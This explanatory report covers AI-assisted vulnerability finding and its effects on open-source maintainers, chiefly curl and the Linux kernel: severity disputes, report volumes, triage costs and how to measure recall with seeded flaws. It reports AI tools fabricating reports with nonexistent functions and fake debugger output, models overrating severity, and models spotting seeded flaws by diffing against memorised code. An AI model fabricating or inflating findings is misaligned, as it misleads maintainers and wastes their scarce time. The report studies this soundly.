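Trained assessors disagree about these choices. For CVE-2025-13523, the organisation that issued the CVE rated the attack complexity, the loss of confidentiality and the loss of integrity as high. An analyst at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated all three as low. The analyst saw no race condition or hard-to-obtain secret that would make the attack difficult, and thought the leaked information was not sensitive. Changing the attack complexity to low raises the score, while the other two changes lower it.

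Sometimes both sides of a disagreement about severity are right. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a CVE that covers two attacks, a difficult one that depends on a race condition and an easy one that only disrupts availability. The issuer scored the difficult attack, which has the greater impact. Someone who combined its impact with the easy attack's complexity would get a higher score that describes neither attack. Version 4 of CVSS splits attack complexity into two metrics to remove some of the ambiguity. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of people who assign these scores, in which 85% called the system inconsistent but 80% still found it useful.

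curl's team refuses to use CVSS. Stenberg objects that curl runs in an almost unlimited number of builds and environments, and that outside organisations fill in the scores that curl leaves out. The team chooses among four levels instead, often by comparing a flaw with recent ones. That takes just as much judgement, but nobody can mistake "low" for a measurement to one decimal place.

Language models tend to overrate the severity of bugs. Feng and colleagues gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays for vulnerability reports, and compared the models' severity scores with those agreed between the vendor and the reporter. The best set-up chose the right severity level for about half of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. Every set-up rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included one worked example, no model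 recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Feng and colleagues' explanation for the drift is likely to last longer. A high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, but a low score implies that no worse route exists, which a report rarely establishes. Ruling out a bug is harder than finding one for the same reason. Newer models may even be better at imagining routes to harm. One report showed that a website let users change their e-mail address without entering their password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that this could lead to a stolen account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When the team separated the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model gave 4.2. People disagreed even more, publishing scores of 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5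 in the NVD.

A model that reads only source code also misses protections outside the code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) lists several that can make a flaw less serious, including login systems in front of the program, firewalls and limits on the number of requests.

### The 45 findings in curl

The batch that curl received from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner on 5 November 2026 shows the same disagreement at the low end of the severity scale. The scanner rated 44 of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low and one as medium, and it listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs. It had therefore separated bugs from vulnerabilities, but curl's maintainers applied a much stricter standard. They accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, including the one rated medium, and graded all five as low. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the claims (91%) were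 real problems but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The remaining four were the three non-bugs and the report whose advice would have created the flaw.

Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The 36 plain bugs made up 80% of the batch, whereas plain bugs made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. Part of this gap arose because the curl team had recently begun to raise its bar for "low" and to mark far-fetched problems as "none". Some of the 36 might have received a CVE a year earlier with the same scanner and code, though Stenberg doesn't say how many.

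The batch also poorly represents what the scanner can find. An Anthropic employee had used the same tool to find the HTTP/2 flaw that curl's team rated high severity, and had reported it in September.

A policy file might have prevented some of the mislabelling. The programmer who found the recursion crash noticed that the scanners had read curl's list of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities, which then had sixteen categories, each with its reasons. Without being asked, the scanners used the list to demote several real bugs. Such a list cannot settle every case. A model can match a leak on an error path to the entry on small leaks, but deciding whether anyone would really use a certain combination of options requires judgement about curl's users.

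### One set of findings, several accuracy rates

Anthropic's earlier and much larger search produced a similar pattern. *Project Glasswing* (2026), in its 22 May update, covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases, reproduced and regraded them.

| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **curl, November 2026** | | |
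| Scanner claimed a vulnerability | 45 | 100% |
| Maintainers saw a real problem | 41 | 91% |
| Maintainers accepted a vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| **Open-source projects, May 2026** | | |
| Model rated the finding high or critical | 1,752 | 100% |
| Reviewers judged it valid | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Reviewers also rated it high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

The reviewers thus accepted 493 findings as real but rated them less severe. The 1,094 include any findings lowered from critical to high, so the share that kept its exact rating may be below 62.4%. That figure is the share that reviewers considered serious, whereas the 11% is the share that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities of any severity.

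A finder, a paid reviewer and a maintainer could honestly report three different accuracy rates for the same findings. Suppose the recursion crash had gone through Anthropic's programme. The finder would count it as correct because the PoC crashes curl. A reviewer would probably count it as valid too, since the dashboard's 94.2% also includes bugs outside a project's threat model. curl's maintainers would count it as a report that found no vulnerability. All three would have understood the code correctly, so an accuracy rate is only useful if its publisher also states who judged the findings and what they counted as correct. Anthropic does part of this by recording the severity that Claude, the firm and the maintainer each assigned.

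The model, an outside firm and the software's maintainers can rate the same flaw very differently. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos rated a flaw in the storage server MinIO as critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium. The attack requires the credential that already controls the whole cluster, and it gives only read access. Mythos also rated a flaw in Temporal, a system that runs long chains of tasks, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low. By the maintainers' account, the attacker needs a namespace (a separate area within the system) that already holds a privileged internal credential.

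Both cases come from an analysis by Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security. Echo examined 27 of Mythos's findings that had received CVEs. Mythos's severity ratings differed from those of maintainers or independent assessors in 14 cases, and were too high in 13 of them. Only one of its eight critical ratings was upheld. The sample is small, but it shows the same tendency as the larger review.

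### Why reporters rate high and maintainers may rate low

Reporters often gain from a high severity rating. Bug bounties usually pay more for more severe flaws, and Stenberg considers it basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a flaw's severity. AI companies can gain too, because large counts of serious flaws make their models look powerful. The Glasswing update opens with the claim that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic does use the reviewers' results to reduce the model's own count for open-source projects from 6,202 to nearly 3,900. That estimate assumes the findings still waiting for review resemble those already reviewed.

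Money doesn't explain the curl batch, however. curl pays no bounties, its maintainers had asked for the scan, and the scanner gave nearly every finding the lowest severity. Rating high when in doubt is also defensible, because an overrated flaw wastes some of a maintainer's time, while an underrated one may leave users exposed. The CVSS user guide recommends assuming a reasonable worst case for library code, since the assessor cannot know every program that uses it.

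Maintainers have reasons to avoid classifying bugs as vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability they accept brings an advisory, a CVE and work for everyone who has to react to it, and curl's team is already overloaded. Stenberg says he aims to decline more reports because the problems don't hurt any users. He also points out that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has ever run into. That is a sensible reason to spend less time on a bug, but it is weak evidence that the bug is harmless, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never produce. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, involved 65,536 slices, so nobody watching ordinary videos would have run into it.

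If curl's maintainers classify a flaw as a plain bug, they still aim to fix it, as they do every bug they know of, but it gets no CVE. Many people who run older versions rely on CVEs to tell them when to update, so they would get no warning. Anyone can object to a rating in curl's public tracker. If the team refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal, and another organisation can issue one.

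There is stronger evidence that finders overrate flaws than that maintainers underrate them. The evidence about maintainers is mostly their incentives and a few frank remarks. Tired maintainers marking everything down don't seem to fully explain the apparent inflation, because the grades of the 493 Glasswing findings were lowered mostly by outside firms that don't have to maintain the software. Anthropic had engaged those firms, so any bias would more likely have favoured the model. For judging a single flaw, the reasons behind its rating are more useful than anyone's incentives. For example, someone who runs Temporal can check whether an outsider could ever obtain the privileged credential that the attack requires. If so, a score of 2.3 is too low for that installation.

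## What AI bug reports cost maintainers and how projects respond

In May 2025 curl received a report of an exploit in its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a PoC, set-up instructions and debugger output, but the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg, who described the case at the FOSDEM conference in February 2026, said he had wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

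Confirming a true report with a working PoC may take only one good test, but to refute a false one, a maintainer has to show that no path through the code triggers the flaw. The HTTP/3 report should have been among the easier ones to refute, since a search of the code shows that the function it names doesn't exist. If a report names real functions and describes a plausible sequence of calls, the maintainer has to check every caller and every option that could lead to the claimed flaw. curl received nine reports in one week of December 2025 and confirmed one. Some of the reports took a long time to debunk, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 27 December 2025, and one was 736 lines long.

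Reporters used to work for hours before they had anything to send, which limited the number of baseless reports. Now anyone can get a vulnerability report from a chatbot and send it within minutes, but the maintainer still has to check it.

### The cost of one confirmed vulnerability

If a team spends an average of *h* hours on each report and confirms a share *p* of reports as vulnerabilities, it spends *h*/*p* hours per confirmed vulnerability. At one hour per report, that is 6.7 hours if the team confirms 15% of reports and 20 hours if it confirms 5%.

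The average combines true and false reports, which may take different amounts of time. If a true report takes *t* hours to confirm, a false one takes *f* hours to refute, and a share *p* of reports are true, the team spends *t* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p* hours per confirmed vulnerability. At *p* = 5%, the team refutes 19 false reports for every true one, and at 15% it refutes fewer than six. When most reports are false, refuting them faster therefore saves much more time than confirming true ones faster.

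An estimate of one hour per report is too low for curl. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. About 5% of reports were genuine at the time, so the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours on reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could take up all of that time. Some of the reports that the team didn't confirm as vulnerabilities still pointed to ordinary bugs, so not all of the time was wasted.

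The formula leaves out the work that follows confirmation, which *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes. The team agrees on a severity with the reporter, writes a patch, identifies the commit that introduced the flaw and the versions affected, and writes an advisory. About a week before the release, it also warns the people who package curl for operating systems. This work grows as reports become more accurate. If the share of correct reports rises from 5% to 15%, the formula gives a third of the effort per confirmed vulnerability, but the team has fifteen patches and advisories to write per hundred reports instead of five.

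Security reports also displace other work. In June 2026 Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for not having merged more of contributors' changes. He explained in his weekly e-mail of 5 June that security reports had kept him from reviewing them. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that a growing list of possible security problems takes a mental toll, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates.

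### curl's reports from 2024 to 2026

curl has published enough figures to show how the problem changed. In 2024 it received 86 reports. Stenberg classed six of them as "AI slop", his term for reports that an AI had made up or got badly wrong. By 28 November 2025 the year's total was 140, with 28 classed as slop, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from almost 13% to below 6%, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of that date.

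The obvious slop accounts for only part of the fall. Without those 28 reports, the team's confirmation rate would still have been only about 7%. Stenberg suspected that many of the other reporters had also relied on AI to reach their faulty conclusions, but admitted this was hard to tell.

Stenberg also blamed money. curl had run a bug bounty since 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why people labelled every report critical. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 16 January. The bounty stopped on 31 January, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The project said in a notice, quoted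 in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

The team moved its reporting from HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, to GitHub at the same time, so it is hard to tell what ending the bounty achieved. Fewer reports came in, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly e-mail of 12 February 2026 that slop had already reached the new inbox and that the lull might be due to the move. GitHub also suited the team badly because it e-mailed the full text of private reports and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*.

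The quality of the reports improved from then on. By April the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, and many more described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When someone asked what the project had done to improve the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had done nothing differently and credited the change to the tooling.

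By late May curl was getting more than one report a day. Halfway to its next release, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, more than for any earlier release. It then stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August. Reports were still fairly rare in mid-August, but in October about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it. Stenberg wrote in his weekly e-mail of 24 October 2026 that he had spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public.

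| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed | Hours per confirmed vulnerability, at one hour per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.7 a week | Almost 13% | About 8 |
| January to November 2025 | 3 a week | Below 6% | At least 17 |
| April 2026 | About 6 a week | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |
| Late May 2026 | More than 7 a week | Not published | Unknown |
| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published | Unknown |

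By the formula, curl spent slightly less assessment time per confirmed vulnerability in April 2026 than in 2024. Total assessment time is far higher, because by May curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024. At ten reports a day, Stenberg's lowest estimate of time per report gives 15 person-hours of assessment daily, about the work of two full-time people, before anyone has written a patch. That estimate dates from 2025, and better PoCs may have shortened assessment since then, though reports have also become longer.

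Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that invented reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the volume of accurate reports is now a much harder challenge. Many people still believe that invented reports are curl's main problem, and some do still arrive. In August, for example, the team banned a researcher whose AI had "grossly misled" him, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 14 August 2026.

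### Whether other projects see the same

Reports to the Linux kernel followed a similar course, according to a news-site comment by Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports (*Significant raise of reports*, 2026). Tarreau wrote that the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week about two years before his comment. That rose to around ten a week over the following year, and he attributed the whole increase to slop. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day. Most of these were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers.

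The kernel team also began to see duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Even an accurate duplicate adds work without revealing a new flaw. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him saying that people spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that a flaw had been fixed weeks earlier. A private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see what others have sent.

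Tarreau also maintains HAProxy, which spreads network traffic across servers, and has seen the same flaw reported there several days in a row. Maintainers of Node.js, the text editor Vim and glibc (the standard C library on most Linux systems) supported Stenberg's account in a discussion covered by the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others saw the trend, people from more than two dozen projects, including Python, Firefox, Django and Wireshark, said they did. Stenberg's list of these projects doesn't include FFmpeg, but a project may be missing only because nobody from it saw the question.

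The poll can't show how common the problem is, since maintainers with too many reports had the most reason to answer. The kernel's numbers are better evidence. The kernel team and curl use different reporting systems, yet both saw mostly bad reports in 2025 and mostly good ones in early 2026. Stenberg says that HackerOne did nothing new that could explain the improvement and that projects outside the platform saw it too. Better AI tools are the most likely cause.

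The timing varies between projects. Stenberg belongs to several other security teams, and reports to those teams barely slowed in July and early August, while curl received few for some time after it reopened.

### Why projects can't simply ignore AI reports

People who object to AI on ethical grounds have told Stenberg to ignore any report made with it. He replies that a vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter how it was found. Some of curl's developers also sell support that includes secure releases, so they are contractually obliged to fix flaws. Ignoring AI reports would now mean ignoring every report, because all of the hundreds curl received in the months before October 2026 involved AI to some extent.

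There is a better case for dismissing reports of minor flaws, whoever found them. The curl team discussed rejecting all low-severity reports but decided against it because reporters could still obtain CVEs on appeal. Stenberg intends to reject only the harmless ones. This saves the work of publishing advisories but little of the work of assessment, because maintainers must still judge each report.

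### Discouraging reports

Ending a bounty takes income from researchers who look for flaws as paid work, and Stenberg knew that curl might lose some skilled ones. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities suggests that it didn't lose much. In June 2026, four months after the last reward, he expected curl to publish perhaps 60 CVEs over the year, far more than in any earlier year. Ending the bounty also didn't keep the number of reports down. Many reporters sincerely believe they are helping, and removing a reward doesn't stop them. A member of the FOSDEM audience said that their project had never paid for reports and had still seen them increase by 600%.

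A submission fee would deter people more directly. Stenberg considered a fee that the project would refund for proper reports, but he thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one accepted. Reporters would break even if the project accepted half of their reports. At curl's rate of 15%, they would lose an average of $7 per report, so the fee would drive away useful reporters along with careless ones. The project would gain that $7, which would not cover an hour of an expert's time.

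Bans affect only people who care about their account. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but a newcomer can open another account the following week. Stenberg found bans mostly ineffective for this reason. Publicly shaming reporters worked somewhat better, but too many bad reports still came in. He also required reporters to say whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped doing so. A ban still makes sense for someone who keeps reporting made-up vulnerabilities, but it is harsh on a beginner who trusted a chatbot once.

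Limits on how much one person may submit are fairer, because they apply to everyone and don't depend on judging a reporter's motives. In October 2026, after a steep rise in code changes written partly by AI, curl cut the number a contributor may have open at once to two. Stenberg wants a reporting system with rate limits and a minimum account age for security reports. A per-person limit would do little against hundreds of people who each send one report, and it would slow down the most productive finders. If curl had allowed AISLE only two open reports at a time in August, the last of its six CVEs might have waited for weeks.

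### Asking reporters to do more of the work

Requiring a PoC moves much of the burden back to the reporter. A maintainer who gets a report without one can ask for a reproducer instead of having to prove that the flaw doesn't exist. The kernel's rules now require reports of AI-found bugs to be concise, use plain text and include a verified reproducer, according to Tom's Hardware. In an April 2026 patch to the kernel's documentation, Tarreau warns that maintainers may ignore reports that nobody has checked by hand.

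Requiring a PoC filters out fewer reports than it did before AI made PoCs easy to write, and the HTTP/3 report shows that an AI can also fake one. But a maintainer can detect a fake PoC by running it, which is usually faster than reading an argument. The rule's main drawback is that it may exclude true reports of flaws that are hard to trigger, such as race conditions. A project can reduce this problem by making exceptions for reports that explain why no reliable PoC exists.

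Length is easier to fix. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and he asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph they wrote themselves. This takes a few minutes for someone who understands the flaw and is probably hard for anyone else. Another of Tarreau's kernel patches, from May 2026, explains which bugs count as security problems. It is meant to reduce the load, because most bugs found with automated tools should go to the ordinary bug tracker.

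Some reporters also send a fix. A good fix saves the maintainer work and shows that the reporter understood the problem. Tarreau wrote in his April patch that reports with a verified fix usually meet the kernel's standards. A bad fix gives the maintainer a second thing to check. At FOSDEM, Stenberg said that the patches AI tools proposed were never good. By October he would accept good AI-assisted changes, but he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. Requiring a fix would be a mistake, because it would exclude people who can find a flaw but not repair it, or push them to send whatever an AI produces.

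Projects could also let an AI screen incoming reports by searching for duplicates, checking that the functions named in a report exist and running the PoC in a sealed environment. Letting it reject reports by itself is riskier. In the study by Li and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of Codex's verdicts on code warnings. If a screening tool were equally accurate on bug reports and erred equally often on true and false ones, it would reject six of every hundred real vulnerabilities, and nobody would notice unless someone reviewed the rejected reports.

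Maintainers can also run AI scanners on their own code before outsiders do. In October 2025 curl finished working through 809 possible issues found by tools from two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 17 October 2025, so the maintainers had to dismiss nearly 700 others. They could do this at their own pace, without a separate private discussion for each one. The scans didn't prevent the surge in reports in 2026, although there would presumably have been even more to report without them.

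### Closing the inbox, then opening it to everyone

The July pause relieved the maintainers at once. The announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), said that the team would ignore security e-mails as well as HackerOne. OpenNET, a Russian open-source news site, noted that people could still propose changes and file ordinary bugs on GitHub, and paying customers kept their support. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the maintainers returning to features and documentation they had neglected for months. Stenberg received one vulnerability report at his private address and ignored it.

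A pause leaves users exposed to any flaw that someone would have reported that month. When intake reopened, no harm had come to light and no flaw had needed an emergency CVE, though the rules for organisations that issue CVEs require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained an advantage, but that nobody knew yet. The timing was also lucky, because curl's only high-severity vulnerability of the year, the HTTP/2 flaw, reached the team in September. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it. If the same report had arrived in early July, it would have waited about a month before anyone read it.

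Handling reports in public can spread the work over more people. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity as ordinary GitHub issues and to use HackerOne only for more serious ones. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the team could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity. He admits that a report takes as much work in public as in private, but he hopes outsiders will help. Researchers already run AI tools over curl's CVEs and fixes whenever they are published, looking for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches, and Stenberg would rather have those results before the release. A public tracker should also reduce duplicates, because reporters can search it first.

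Users of curl bear the risk of public reports, because attackers can read them too. The change is smaller than it may appear, because the team was already publishing fixes for minor vulnerabilities before a release. It didn't mention that those fixes concerned security, though, and now attackers don't have to guess which ones matter. curl normally has a release every eight weeks, so a minor flaw could be public for most of that time before users get the fix. The kernel's rules go further and treat all bugs found with AI as public from the start, since other people with the same tools can find them. Handling minor flaws publicly seems a reasonable trade-off for a project that can barely keep up, as long as someone recognises the serious ones before they reach the public tracker.

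### Who pays for triage

The organisation that runs a scanner can pay people to check its findings before maintainers see them, as Anthropic does with its outside security firms. The organisation then pays for the work of refuting false findings instead of leaving it to maintainers, which gives it a reason to improve its scanner.

Even so, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that some maintainers had asked it to slow disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. Those findings had already been through triage, so more checking wouldn't have solved the problem. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, according to dashboard figures quoted in an Openwall post (2026). Slower disclosure gives maintainers more time, but it also leaves known flaws in the software for longer, and other people may find them in the meantime. The finder could instead pay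 for some of the repair work, or send the worst flaws first and hold back the rest until the project can handle them.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to coordinate scanning, validate findings and decide which flaws need fixing first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, subtitled her article about it "All that Glitters is Not Patched". After Anthropic's May update, she had already called writing and installing patches the bottleneck. Validating findings would spare maintainers many false and duplicate reports, but they would still need time or money to fix the real flaws.

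Companies that build products on open-source software benefit most directly from the repairs, and Stenberg wants more of them to buy support contracts so that curl can pay more developers. No company owns curl, and it doesn't belong to a foundation that could fund it. In May he wrote that he expected nothing significant to change. During the July pause, paying customers would still get help while everyone else had to wait. That gave companies an unusually strong reason to sign up, but no new customers did.

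## Measuring how many vulnerabilities an AI finder misses

When maintainers confirm an AI finder's reports, they don't learn how many vulnerabilities it missed. If the finder reports 30 vulnerabilities in a program and all 30 are real, the program may have 31 vulnerabilities or 3,000.

For this reason, Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems by precision rather than recall. Li and colleagues measured recall, but only on a benchmark of known flaws. On current projects, they counted just the warnings and false alarms.

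Seeding supplies the missing total, because testers know how many flaws they planted.

### How to run a seeded test

The tester first chooses which kinds of flaw to plant, and this choice can change the score. A finder that catches all 40 planted memory errors and 5 of 10 planted missing permission checks scores 90%. On a web application where four out of five real flaws are missing permission checks, the same finder would catch about 60%. The tester should therefore plant each kind of flaw in the same proportion as in the project's past vulnerabilities and report a separate score for each kind.

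The flaws go into real code similar to what the finder will later search. A mistake stands out in a ten-line sample but is harder to spot in FFmpeg's parser for one video format, where many of the 3,684 lines look suspicious but are fine.

Next the tester writes a PoC for each flaw that works on the seeded program and fails on the original, to confirm that the flaw can be triggered. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) shows why this step is needed. It tested *fuzzers*, programs that run software on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. One target was a JPEG decoder with 97 inserted bugs that came without triggering inputs. The fuzzers triggered one. The other 96 may have been misses, or they may have been in places that no input can reach, in which case they weren't vulnerabilities and shouldn't have counted.

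The tester must also hide the changes, because a model can find flaws by comparing the code with a clean copy. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), a study of hardware designs with injected flaws, a language model that could compare a design directly with the original found 83% of the flaws, and three set-ups that retrieved similar code found 75–77%. Because these scores are so close, the models may have been just spotting differences rather than analysing security. A real audit has no clean copy to compare with, so the tester deletes the version history, cuts off internet access and makes harmless edits elsewhere in the code. Even then, a model may have memorised a popular open-source file well enough to detect a missing line, so private code is safer.

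The finder then runs with its normal model, instructions, time limit and number of attempts. More attempts can raise recall a lot. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) report that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of three attempts at a known FFmpeg flaw. If the true chance of success were two-thirds per attempt, one attempt would miss the flaw a third of the time, but three attempts would all miss it only about 4% of the time. A recall figure therefore measures the whole set-up, not the model alone. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make the same point about benchmark scores in general and criticise leaderboards for publishing only the model and the score.

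Finally, the tester scores the reports by cause. David and Gervais's test included two flaws in the same FFmpeg file, and GPT-5.5 once reported one when the test was for the other, which counted as a miss even though the reported vulnerability was real. They gave credit only if a report had the right location, cause and trigger and a plausible impact. They judged the reports by hand because matching keywords couldn't reliably tell a report of the intended flaw from a report of a different one.

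The tester should also count false alarms, since a finder that flags everything has perfect recall. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), four general-purpose models each flagged between 60% and 69% of the code samples as vulnerable. Flagging 69% of samples at random would give an average recall of 69%. The exact rates may not carry over to whole projects, because the samples were isolated functions and the paper promotes its own specialised model.

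### From a score to an estimated total

Suppose the finder reports 45 of 50 seeded flaws, a recall of 90%, and also reports 30 real vulnerabilities that nobody planted. If it is equally good at finding both sorts, the share of seeded flaws that it found should roughly equal the share of real ones:

45/50 ≈ 30/N, so N ≈ 30 × 50/45 ≈ 33

The program would then contain about 33 real vulnerabilities, three of them still unreported. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and seeing what share of the tagged fish turn up in a later catch.

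The result depends partly on luck, and the finder might have caught 43 or 48 of another 50 flaws of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for recall, given 45 found out of 50, runs from about 78% to 97%. A finder with a true recall of 78% would find 45 or more only about one time in forty, and one with a true recall of 97% would find 45 or fewer about as rarely. Finding 450 out of 500 would narrow the interval to roughly 87–92%.

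| Recall on real flaws | Estimated total | Still unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 31 | 1 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 78% | 38 | 8 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |

The last row may be the true one even though it lies outside the interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of seeded flaws, but it assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones. If they are harder to find and the finder catches only half of them, the program has 60 flaws and the tester's estimate is 27 too low. Planting thousands more flaws of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

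The calculation also treats the 50 flaws as 50 separate trials. If ten of them are copies of one mistake, a finder will probably find all ten or none, depending on whether it recognises that mistake. The interval then understates the true uncertainty.

### Where the test flaws come from

The easiest way to get many flaws is to have a program insert them. LAVA, short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition, runs the target on a sample input and looks for input bytes that the target reads but hardly uses. It then adds code later in the same run that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular number. LAVA-M, a widely used test set, has 2,265 such bugs in four small Unix utilities. According to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), each bug is triggered by a four-byte value, which a random guess would match about once in four billion tries.

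But the program contains the value, so a fuzzer can copy it from there. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) cites experiments in which fairly simple techniques found every LAVA-M bug. A language model reading the source code might find them even more easily, because the code LAVA inserts calls functions named `lava_get` and `lava_set`.

Magma, another test set for fuzzers, puts old vulnerabilities back into newer versions of the same programs, so its flaws are mistakes that real programmers made, in the places where they made them. Bundt and colleagues describe Magma as high in quality but fairly small, because people have to select and insert each flaw by hand. It is less suitable for testing AI because the fixes are public, and a model trained on a fix may detect that it is missing. The IBM system described earlier, which turns old fixes into search rules, could do very well on such a test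 without being able to find a new kind of flaw.

A tester can avoid editing the code by using an old version from just before a CVE was fixed. This leaves no unnatural change for the finder to notice, but the test contains only flaws that somebody has already found. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a program that reads JSON, a common text format. If people look for bugs by feeding it random text, they will mostly find bugs in its JSON parser. A test built from those bugs will favour tools that are good at breaking the parser over tools that get past it into the rest of the program.

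Experts can also write new flaws by hand. These can be of any kind and have no public fix, but each one takes skilled work, so the sets tend to be small. A language model could write flaws much faster, but it might produce textbook mistakes that language models also find easily, especially if the same model writes and searches for them. A tester could use one model to write the flaws and another to search for them, have an expert check the flaws, and compare recall on them with recall on hand-written ones.

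A test set that draws vulnerabilities from several sources makes such comparisons possible. The test set in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) has 54 vulnerabilities: 19 based on CVEs, 20 from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and 15 that the researchers inserted by hand.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had written most of the flaws by hand. They modelled these flaws on old vulnerabilities but didn't copy any, so that the language models couldn't have seen the flaws in training.

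According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the final contained 63 seeded vulnerabilities, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 seeded vulnerabilities, so Cybersecurity Dive reported lower percentages. In one place, DARPA's corrected page describes the 68% patching rate as a share of the vulnerabilities found, but it is a share of those seeded.

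| Result | Out of 70 (first announced) | Out of 63 (corrected) | Out of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 found | 77% | 86% | |
| 43 patched | 61% | 68% | 80% |

The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems. The winning system's own recall was lower because it failed to run on any challenges from Apache POI, a Java project in which several other teams found flaws. Two other strong systems stopped working partway through.

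Many of the flaws were also easy to find. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The organisers had made some of these easy on purpose, to test patching rather than finding. The competitors found 22 (76%) of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't. For 15 of those 22, though, the organisers had shown the systems the recent code change that contained the flaw. That is a fair test of checking new code as it arrives, but the task is much easier than auditing a whole program.

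The easy flaws also make it harder to compare these results with the semifinal a year earlier. According to slides from the competition (AIxCC), the systems found 22 of 59 flaws in the semifinal, or 37%. The systems clearly improved, but the flaws and rules also changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that recall more than doubled.

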